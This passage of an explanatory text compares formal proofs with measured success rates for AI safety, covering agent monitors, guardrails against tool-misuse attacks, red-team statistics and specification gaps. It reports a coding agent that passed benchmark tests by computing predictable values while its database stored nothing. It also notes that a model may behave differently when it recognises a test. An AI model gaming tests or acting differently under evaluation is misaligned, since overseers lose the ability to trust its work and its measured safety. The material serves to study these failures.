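Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly when the system is far from danger, but does not let it fall at all at the edge of the safe set, where h = 0. If the system starts in the safe set and always chooses an action that meets the condition, it never leaves the set, provided that h and the controller satisfy some technical smoothness requirements.

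If the vehicle accelerates at a, then dh/dt = −v − va/5. With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the condition becomes a ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s, this gives:

| Free distance | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

A filter can replace each proposed action with the nearest permitted one, much as a projection layer does with a network's predictions. The vehicle then slows gradually instead of braking as hard as it can at the last moment. The calculation assumes the filter acts continuously, so a computer that acts only at intervals needs an extra margin.

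Barrier functions show that a system always stays safe. *Lyapunov functions* show that it settles into a desired state. A Lyapunov function V is zero in that state and positive everywhere else, and it satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −γ(V),

where γ is strictly increasing and γ(0) = 0. So V keeps falling towards zero. For example, suppose a cruise control aims for 10 m/s and always accelerates at 10 − v. With V = (v − 10)², we get dV/dt = −2V, so the speed gets ever closer to 10 m/s.

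### Neural networks as certificates

School physics is enough to find h for a braking vehicle, but nobody may be able to write down such a function for a robot or a power grid. A neural network can learn one instead. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a general approach of this kind, which typically works like this:

1. A program simulates the system and records samples of how its state changes.
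2. It trains a small network until the certificate's conditions hold on every sample.
3. An SMT solver searches all the states for one where the conditions fail.
4. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the samples and trains the network again.

If the solver shows that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate. As with a loop invariant, the conditions concern only one step at a time, so the solver doesn't have to check the system's entire future behavior.

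*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) used this method to verify computer hardware. One example is a buffer that repeatedly fills up to seven packets and empties again. To prove that the buffer will always become full again, the network learns a *ranking function*, which here counts down the steps until the buffer is next full. The count never exceeds 14 and falls at every step while the buffer isn't full. It can't fall below zero, so the buffer must eventually fill.

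The experiments covered 194 tasks based on ten hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of eight and five units.

| Tool | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 180 | 93% |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 | 80% |
| nuXmv (academic) | 117 | 60% |
| ABC (academic) | 57 | 29% |

Results varied widely between designs. The neural method failed on all ten tasks for a video controller because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved all ten. The neural method can also be slow on easy problems, and it took minutes on one design that the other three tools verified in under a second. Checking usually took longer than training. The program converts the network to whole-number arithmetic before the check, so the solver checks exactly the function that serves as the certificate and rounding can't invalidate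 the result.

Certificates can also cover systems subject to random disturbances, such as a robot in gusty wind. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a controller together with a function V that shows it will probably reach a target without entering an unsafe region. V has to meet four conditions:

- It is never negative.
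- It is at most 1 in every starting state.
- It is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
- Until the system reaches the target or V exceeds λ, V falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step.

Because V is never negative and tends to fall, the chance that it ever climbs from 1 to λ is at most 1/λ. With λ = 100, the system therefore reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 99%.

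This formal guarantee is about a probability in the model, and it assumes that people know how the system moves and how the disturbances are distributed. For a task with five such stages in a row, the guarantee would drop to about 95%. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) combined controllers for separate stages and proved a tighter bound for each, which gives a stronger guarantee for the whole task. They tested the method in a simulated environment with nine rooms.

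### Rules for software agents

An AI agent that uses software acts through *tool calls*, such as requests to send an email or run a program. The software that carries out these calls can check each one first.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such checks. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. This one makes the agent ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family:

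```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or have the language model reconsider, instead of asking the user. Evaluating the conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task.

Every transfer triggers the rule, whatever the agent's reasons. But the condition `is_to_family_member` is an ordinary function that a person or a language model has to write, and AgentSpec doesn't prove it correct. The evidence that the rules work comes from tests.

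In one test, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 750 risky programming instructions, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules held back 333 of these programs for inspection. The reviewers judged 58 of those harmless and let them run, so about one in six was a false alarm. Most of the 89 programs that the rules let through didn't contain the risky code the instructions asked for.

In another test, an agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, at rates of up to 79% depending on the category. With the rules it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules using the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the rules might do worse against risks that nobody described in advance.

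They also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the robot, about 96% of the tasks these rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules stopped only 71% of the hazardous tasks. For example, the rules didn't stop the robot from heating a kettle filled with wine. One rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) formally verifies the code that checks an agent's actions. A user describes a security policy in ordinary language, and a language model writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, together with preconditions and postconditions. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and uses the verifier Nagini to prove that the function meets these conditions. The function then checks each action before the agent carries it out.

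They tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks that try to make agents misuse their tools. They compared it with a guardrail in which a language model judges each action directly. Both stopped every attack, but they differed in how much of the agents' legitimate work survived:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeed without a defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack, guardrail | Tasks completed under attack, VeriGuard |
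|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 62% | 40% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 77% | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 70% | 45% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 100% | 68% | 85% |

Results depended heavily on how VeriGuard responded to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed no tasks when VeriGuard ended the whole task after detecting an attack. Blocking only the offending tool call raised the completion rate to 45%. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised it to 62%, but 12% of attacks then succeeded. Combining the last two methods gave a completion rate of 63%, with no successful attacks.

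In a separate test of which users may do what on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o blocked 99% of forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked should have been allowed.

These figures don't show how much the proof contributes. Miculicich and colleagues say that the steps before formal verification had already reduced successful attacks to zero. The proof covers only the function, whose inputs a language model extracts from the agent's data. If the model misreads an email address, the function still works as proved, but on the wrong address. A language model also writes the conditions, so Miculicich and colleagues say that the user has to check that the conditions express what the user wants.

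### What a monitor needs to know

A monitor can check some rules by looking at a single action. To enforce "never send email outside the company", it needs only the recipient's address and the company's domain. To enforce a rule about transfers to family members, it also needs a list of relatives, but no record of the agent's earlier actions.

Other rules depend on history. If payments must not exceed $500 a day, whether a $100 payment is allowed depends on how much has already been paid that day. Under the rule "Get the customer's consent before sharing the file", sharing is allowed only if the customer has already consented. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that tool calls that are ordinary individually can form a harmful sequence. It proposes writing such policies in a temporal logic that can refer to data and time limits, and checking them with an existing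 monitoring program. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that turns each decision about an agent's history into a single query for an SMT solver.

The history may also involve several agents. Suppose information from a patient's record must not leave a hospital. If one agent summarises the record and another emails the summary, the monitor has to track where the summary came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a system whose rules can cover such chains across agents.

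Obligations about the future are harder to enforce. If an agent must eventually delete a temporary copy, a monitor can't reject any action for breaking the rule, because the agent could always delete the copy later. The rule becomes enforceable if it has a deadline or if the monitor checks it before the agent finishes. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out that some policy languages can require an earlier event but not a follow-up action. Its contracts also list the agent's obligations separately from assumptions about its environment, such as the assumption that a payment tool reports every transfer correctly.

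To enforce some rules, such as "don't delete anything that another program needs", a monitor has to predict what an action will break. Sometimes it can check a whole plan before the agent starts. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, a system that translates an agent's plan into a model with finitely many states and checks it against temporal rules. This check is only as reliable as the model's predictions of what each step will do. A program can calculate exactly what a bank balance will be after a transfer, but nobody has a comparable model of how a customer will react to an email. It's an open question how far such models can extend to the wider world.

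A monitor doesn't need to predict an action's consequences if designers give it a stricter rule that it can check from the action alone, such as asking the user before every deletion. The user then has to judge the consequences, and many of the interruptions will be unnecessary.

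## How a proof differs from a measured success rate

Someone who calls a system reliable may be making either of two claims:

- for every input x in a set X, the property holds;
- for an input x drawn at random from a distribution D, the property fails with probability at most p.

A proof gives a formal guarantee, which a single counterexample would refute, however rare that input is. A measured success rate supports a statistical guarantee, which allows some failures without identifying the inputs that cause them. People usually have to estimate that rate from a sample, so the claim also needs a confidence level, such as 95%, to allow for the chance that the sample contained unusually few failures.

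### What clean tests show

Suppose a company asks a chatbot n independent, randomly chosen questions and gets no harmful answers. If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the company can solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

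p ≈ 3/n.

This is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where a complication may be possible even if no patient in a trial had it.

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses would lead to 1,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show this. To establish a rate below one in a billion, the company would need three billion clean tests, which would take 95 years at one per second.

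Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a test of 520 prompts. A clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. Kaur also calculates that someone who at first considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should, after a clean result, give the higher rate a probability of only 7%. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher one falls only from 50% to 44%. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

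Tests can be far more informative if they separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as clean results on about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark used to detect a 0.1% failure rate. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both kinds provides no evidence. But people seldom know these percentages.

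Language models have so many users that rare failures matter. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if it hadn't produced one yet, and used the highest of these probabilities to predict the worst case in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are useful warnings but not upper bounds, because about a third of the forecasts for the worst query were too low across all the sizes they tried.

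### How errors compound

An agent that gets each of N steps right with probability p, independently of the others, completes them all with probability pᴺ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, its chance of completing all 1,000 steps of a task is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula to show how much small improvements in per-step accuracy matter. At 99% accuracy, the chance of finishing without an error falls below one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps.

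The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. In practice, an early mistake can cause later ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts 33% for tasks four times as long, but the model completed only 22.2%. The average over all ten models fell less sharply, from 76.3% to 50.5%, whereas the formula predicts 34% for a model that starts at 76.3%. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes can do much better than the formula predicts. In a simple model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), long-run success depends mainly on how often agents do this.

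If we don't assume that failures at different steps are independent, we can say only that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the chances for each step. For 1,000 steps with a 0.1% risk each, that sum is 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

Formal guarantees don't weaken in this way. If every action that a monitor allows leaves a vehicle able to stop, the vehicle can still stop after 1,000 actions. Likewise, programmers can combine 1,000 verified functions without losing certainty if each function's result meets the preconditions of the next. But the proofs all rely on the same trusted base, so one bug in the checker could invalidate all of them.

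### Attackers and changing conditions

Suppose a bug makes a bank's login program accept the code 000000 for every account. Testers who try 3,000 random codes have only a 0.3% chance of finding the bug. If they miss it, they would correctly conclude that the program accepts fewer than 0.1% of wrong codes, since it accepts about one in a million. But an attacker who knows the code can open every account. An attempt to prove that the program accepts only the right code would have failed and might have exposed the bug.

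Attackers can also exploit the randomness of language models. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, somebody who submits it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Jones and colleagues found that many attacks that seem not to work have a small chance of success.

A statistical guarantee can also fail without an attacker when the inputs change. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 10% of questions in Spanish and none in English. If 1% of the test questions are in Spanish, its failure rate on the test is 0.1%. If the company then launches the chatbot in Spain and all the questions there are in Spanish, the rate rises to 10%, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

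In general, if no input becomes more than k times as likely as it was in the tests, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of k. Here k is 100, because the share of Spanish questions went from 1% to 100%. If users ask questions that could never have appeared in the tests, no such k exists, and the measured rate gives no bound on the new one. *Science of Safe AI* warns that this can happen in medicine, where each new patient may be unlike those in the training data.

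A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Kaur explains that more tests of the same kind would then add little, because they would all measure how the model behaves when it is being tested.

Neither problem affects a formal guarantee as long as the inputs stay in X. The guarantee doesn't apply outside X, so attackers look for inputs there or for weaknesses in the trusted base.

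### Conformal prediction

Several methods combine features of proofs and tests. *Conformal prediction* turns a model's predictions into ranges that contain the right answer with a stated probability.

Suppose a company uses a model to predict delivery times. The company takes 99 past deliveries that it didn't use for training and sorts the model's errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 12 minutes, the company gives each new customer the predicted time plus or minus 12 minutes.

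This works if the new delivery and the 99 old ones are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of the 100 deliveries is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With a probability of 90% it is among the 90 smallest, in which case it is at most 12 minutes. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) gives the general statement. If (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) are exchangeable, then

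Pr[Yₙ₊₁ is in C(Xₙ₊₁)] ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X) is the range for the input X and α is the permitted error rate, here 10%.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the model. A bad model produces wide ranges, but they still contain the right answer often enough. The theorem does assume exchangeability, so ranges based on summer deliveries may be too narrow during a snowstorm.

The probability is also an average over all cases. If 90% of deliveries go to a city and 10% to the countryside, the company could be right about every city delivery and wrong about every rural one, and still meet the 90% target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that an unusual set of past examples could make the ranges wrong for nearly all future cases. The theorem would still hold because its probability also averages over the possible sets of past examples.

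The company can reduce the problem by calculating separate ranges for large groups, such as city and rural customers, but it can't extend this to individual customers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees for each individual case are impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

### Randomised smoothing

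Randomised smoothing takes a network's most common answer to many noisy copies of an image. It can guarantee that no small change to the image will alter that answer, even if the network is too large for the tools that prove local robustness.

Let p be the probability that the network answers "stop sign" after the program adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each colour value. If p is more than one half, a theorem that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 shows that the most common answer stays the same for every change smaller than

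R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The theorem holds because moving the image slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap enough that "stop sign" must remain the majority answer.

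Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. Suppose the network answers "stop sign" for every one of 100,000 noisy copies. The calculation behind the 3/n bound, with 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, gives other answers a probability of at most 6.9/100,000, so p is at least 0.99993 and R is at least 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.95. For an image made of 3,072 numbers, this covers changing every number by about 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

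The program generates the noise itself, so the noise distribution is known and can't shift after testing. Unlucky noise is the only statistical risk, and it leads to a wrong certificate for a given image at most 0.1% of the time. If the certificate is right, it covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker. But the program has to run the network 100,000 times for one image.

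### Bounds on what a language model will write

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so a program can calculate the exact probability of any particular response. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use this to limit how likely a model is to break a rule when it answers a given prompt. Their tool works as follows:

1. It starts with an empty response.
2. It picks the most probable response or beginning of a response that it hasn't dealt with yet.
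3. If this is only a beginning, the tool runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
4. If it is a complete response, a program decides whether it follows the rule.
5. The tool updates its bounds and returns to step 2.

Suppose the tool has found complete responses that follow the rule, whose probabilities total 0.50, and others that break it, whose probabilities total 0.30, with the remaining 0.20 still unresolved. The probability that the model follows the rule is then between 0.50 and 0.70. These bounds need no confidence level, and they are valid whenever the user stops the search.

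Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule. For toxic language, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a random-sampling method, and it ran the models less than a quarter as often. For insecure code, it identified 1.2 times as many.

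The figure of 7.6 overstates the advantage over ordinary testing. The sampling method in the comparison also had to produce bounds that were certain, so it could count only the exact probabilities of the responses it had seen. Each long response has a tiny probability, so those bounds stayed wide. A statistician would draw a conclusion much sooner, because 20 toxic responses in a sample of 70 are enough to say with more than 99% confidence that the true rate is above 10%. Compared with that estimate, BEAVER adds a bound that is certain and a systematic way to find responses that a few samples could miss.

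The bounds also have a narrow scope. The responses were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, because the number of possible continuations grows quickly with length. The calculation applies only to the model's unmodified probabilities, and it requires access to them. A neural network labeled responses as toxic, so those results are exact only for its labels, which may not match actual toxicity.

Each bound covers one prompt, so nothing has to be proved about all prompts. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues randomly sampled system prompts designed to make the models misbehave. On a privacy task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky for each of the five models, meaning the model would reveal one of a list of leaked email addresses more than 10% of the time. This combines an exact claim about the responses to each sampled prompt with a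 statistical claim about such prompts in general.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which people can review. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same logic, and an SMT solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

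AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example. The rule is that full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months can take parental leave. An employee writes that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot says she is eligible. The translation is:

- premises: full-time is true, and months worked = 18;
- claim: eligible for parental leave is true.

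The solver shows that the claim follows and returns "valid". AWS describes this step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation "may contain errors". If a language model misses the word "part-time" in a question, the solver's proof will be correct but won't apply to the employee in the question.

The solver is useful because language models also make mistakes in reasoning. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a policy for park tickets with discounts, fees, tax and credits sold below face value. A senior has $35.40, and a chatbot says this isn't enough. Without credits the total is $35.75, but the solver found that buying $15 of credits for $9 reduces it to about $35.34. Two Claude models had accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

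A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The service may return "valid" for this if no variable records whether the note is fake. The service also doesn't block anything itself, so the company's software has to act on the result.

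AWS advertises the service with a figure of 99%. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't define this accuracy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) calls it "accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still promises "up to 99% accuracy". The figure probably refers to a measure that An and colleagues call soundness:

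soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all answers checked).

This is not soundness in the logical sense, which allows no wrong approvals at all. An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers, three times each, and compared it with language models that judged the answers directly:

| Method | Wrong approvals | Correct approvals | "Soundness" | Approvals that were right | Correct answers approved |
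|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Three language-model judges that agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |

The version that exceeds 99% made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. But it approved only 179 answers, so more than one approval in 18 was wrong. It also failed to approve 85% of the correct answers. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

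A service that never approved anything would have a "soundness" of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards such caution, so they also report how many correct answers the service approves. They chose the measure because companies that handle thousands of conversations want to know how likely a request is to get a wrong approval. That probability depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. In the test, two thirds of the answers were correct, and the service approved 1.8% of the incorrect ones, which was 0.6% of all answers. At the same rate, it would wrongly approve 1.8% of all answers from a chatbot that was always wrong.

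Requiring three translations to agree reduces errors, but agreement doesn't prove that a translation is right, because all three models may mistranslate a sentence in the same way. Having people review the rules also helps. After several hours of work on an airline's refund policy, the service made no wrong approvals in a test. However, the test included only 18 answers that it should have rejected, so the 95% upper bound on its rate of wrong approvals for such answers is 15%.

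When the service doesn't approve a chatbot's answer, the chatbot can use the service's feedback to try again. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But each attempt also gives the service another chance to approve an answer wrongly. In a separate test with up to ten revisions, the service eventually approved an answer to one of 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the source documents.

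The service's overall reliability is therefore a measured rate, even though one step is formal. It made a third as many wrong approvals as the three judges, but fewer than half as many correct ones. Its clearer advantage is that a person can inspect the translation and the rules behind each verdict.

### When a measurement is better evidence

A proof can be about a property that hardly matters. Suppose one company proves that its medical chatbot always produces valid JSON, while another has doctors check 3,000 randomly chosen answers and finds no dangerous advice. The doctors' test can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, but a patient has much more reason to trust the second chatbot because the test measures what the patient cares about.

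Tests also cover parts of a system that a proof assumes to be correct. A test runs the program with the real compiler, runtime and hardware, which is how tests of the verified zlib exposed a memory error outside the proofs. *Science of Safe AI* calls testing and simulation crucial for critical systems, although they provide no formal guarantee. It also reports a concern that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. For example, a car that brakes for every shadow may be hit from behind.

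In some fields, measurement is the only option. For example, nobody has a mathematical model of the human body good enough to prove a drug safe. Kaur recalls that regulators once accepted small trials without observed side effects as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, they required trials large enough to detect a stated level of harm. Developers can plan AI tests the same way, by deciding which failure rate would be unacceptable and calculating how many tests they need to rule it out.

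A proof is the better choice when people can write down the property they care about and even rare failures would be serious, especially if attackers choose the inputs or a system has to take very many steps. Encryption software is a good example. If failures are easy to correct and conditions are stable, as with film recommendations, a measured rate is usually enough.

### Combining the two

If a proof covers every input in X, failures can occur only outside X, so

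Pr[failure] ≤ Pr[x is not in X].

People can then use tests to estimate how often inputs fall outside X. For the vehicle that brakes for obstacles, the proof assumes braking of at least 5 m/s². Suppose engineers measure 3,000 randomly chosen stops on the roads where the vehicle will drive, and every one meets this limit. They can say with 95% confidence that braking is too weak in at most 0.1% of stops on those roads. If the proof's other assumptions hold, the collision risk per stop is no higher than that.

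Other methods combine proof and measurement differently. Certified accuracy uses a proof for each test image and averages the results over the images. A self-proving model has a checker that is reliable on every input, and tests measure how often the checker accepts the model's proofs.

The combined guarantee for the vehicle still depends on the roads and weather staying the same. But the engineers no longer have to test every combination of speed, distance and driver behaviour, because the proof covers those. They can concentrate on measuring the brakes, and repeat the measurements when winter comes.

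## Whether the specification says what people meant

A checker compares an output with the specification, not with what people meant by it. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term *intent gap* for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. His example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user might want to keep a single copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4), while another might want to remove every number that occurs more than once (1, 3, 4). A language model that picks the wrong reading can still prove that its program meets a specification based on that reading.

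Lahiri also writes a formal postcondition for the second reading. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. This rules out 1, 2, 3, 4 but allows 1, 1, 3, 4, because it doesn't limit how often a number may occur in the result. So even a two-line specification written by a specialist can accept a result that no user would want.

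People who write a proof by hand spend so long on it that they have a good chance of noticing a bad specification. When AI systems write millions of lines of proof in a few weeks, nobody works through the proof that closely, and a mismatch between the specification and what people intended becomes the most likely problem with a verified result.

### Theorems that don't match their descriptions

Buzzard's first question about Lean code is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. In his Xena Project essay, he illustrates it with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A natural attempt to write this in Lean is:

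for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. In Lean, ℕ includes zero, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. The mistake is fairly harmless, because no valid proof of a false statement exists and people will investigate why they can't find one. But someone could easily prove the statement's negation and announce that Lean had checked a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

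Other mistakes make a false claim provable. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark by Cornish and colleagues for *autoformalisation*, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. The benchmark includes the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). A translation model called Kimina declared x to be a natural number, although the x that satisfies 3ˣ = 5 is about 1.46. Because no natural number satisfies the equation, the translated statement is vacuously true and Lean will accept a proof of it. Cornish and colleagues found such silent changes in all the specially trained models they tested, especially those best at translating correct statements.

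A formal theorem can also be right but cover less than people assume. Of the 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from that paper, though Buzzard considers it impressive in its own right.

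A Lean expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but some statements depend on a huge number of definitions. In November 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Lean's mathematical library. The company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully.

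He thinks Axiom's proof is the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly. If a wrong definition had dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false and the proof impossible. But a proof wouldn't expose every mistake. If the definition of a simple group were too narrow, for example, the theorem would cover fewer groups and still be true.

### A database that stored nothing

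Specifications often fail because of something nobody thought to write down. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case from a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent sped up a key-value store about sixfold. A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The program passed its tests but no longer stored anything. The values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one instead of looking it up.

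*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), by Stoica and colleagues, distinguishes two gaps that allow such failures. The *requirement gap* is between what people want and the requirements they state. The *model gap* is between the conditions people assume when they check a program and those it will meet in real use. Lorica sees both in the database case. Nobody had stated that the program must store whatever users give it, and the benchmark used predictable values, which real users wouldn't supply.

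A formal specification would have caught this shortcut. It could require that, for every name and every value, a request for the name returns the value most recently saved under it. A program that guesses values from a pattern fails as soon as someone saves a value that doesn't fit, so no proof that it meets the specification would exist.

But *Reality Is the Final Verifier* points out that a requirement to "put and get values" may leave out that the database must keep values after a crash. A program that holds everything in temporary memory would satisfy the formal rule above but lose all its data in a power cut. To rule this out, people have to state what must survive a crash. They also need a mathematical description of how the disk behaves when the power fails, and that description may be wrong.

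The requirement gap has several causes besides omission. A requirement can be ambiguous, like the request to remove duplicates. Two requirements can conflict, as when encrypting every request prevents the system from meeting a strict time limit and nobody has decided which matters more. A specification can also become wrong when regulations or products change, even though every proof based on it remains valid.

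### Is faithful translation impossible?

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that translating mathematical language faithfully into a formal language is harder than any computational problem. Their argument covers both proofs and definitions.

For proofs, they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that if x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof doesn't confirm the original argument. A system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it is likely to repair or replace a bad argument.

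Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. The written proof bounds a certain number of derivatives of one function using four more derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs five more and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean therefore hasn't checked the written proof. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be true.

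Lorica notes in response that a different proof of the intended statement still establishes it. That is enough for most uses of spec-based AI, because a user who wants a correct program doesn't care which proof shows it is correct. Which proof is used often matters to mathematicians, because they want to understand the argument and reuse its intermediate steps. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a system that matches each step of a written proof from Euclid's *Elements* to steps of a formal one. The system aims to follow the written proof more faithfully than earlier systems, but not perfectly.

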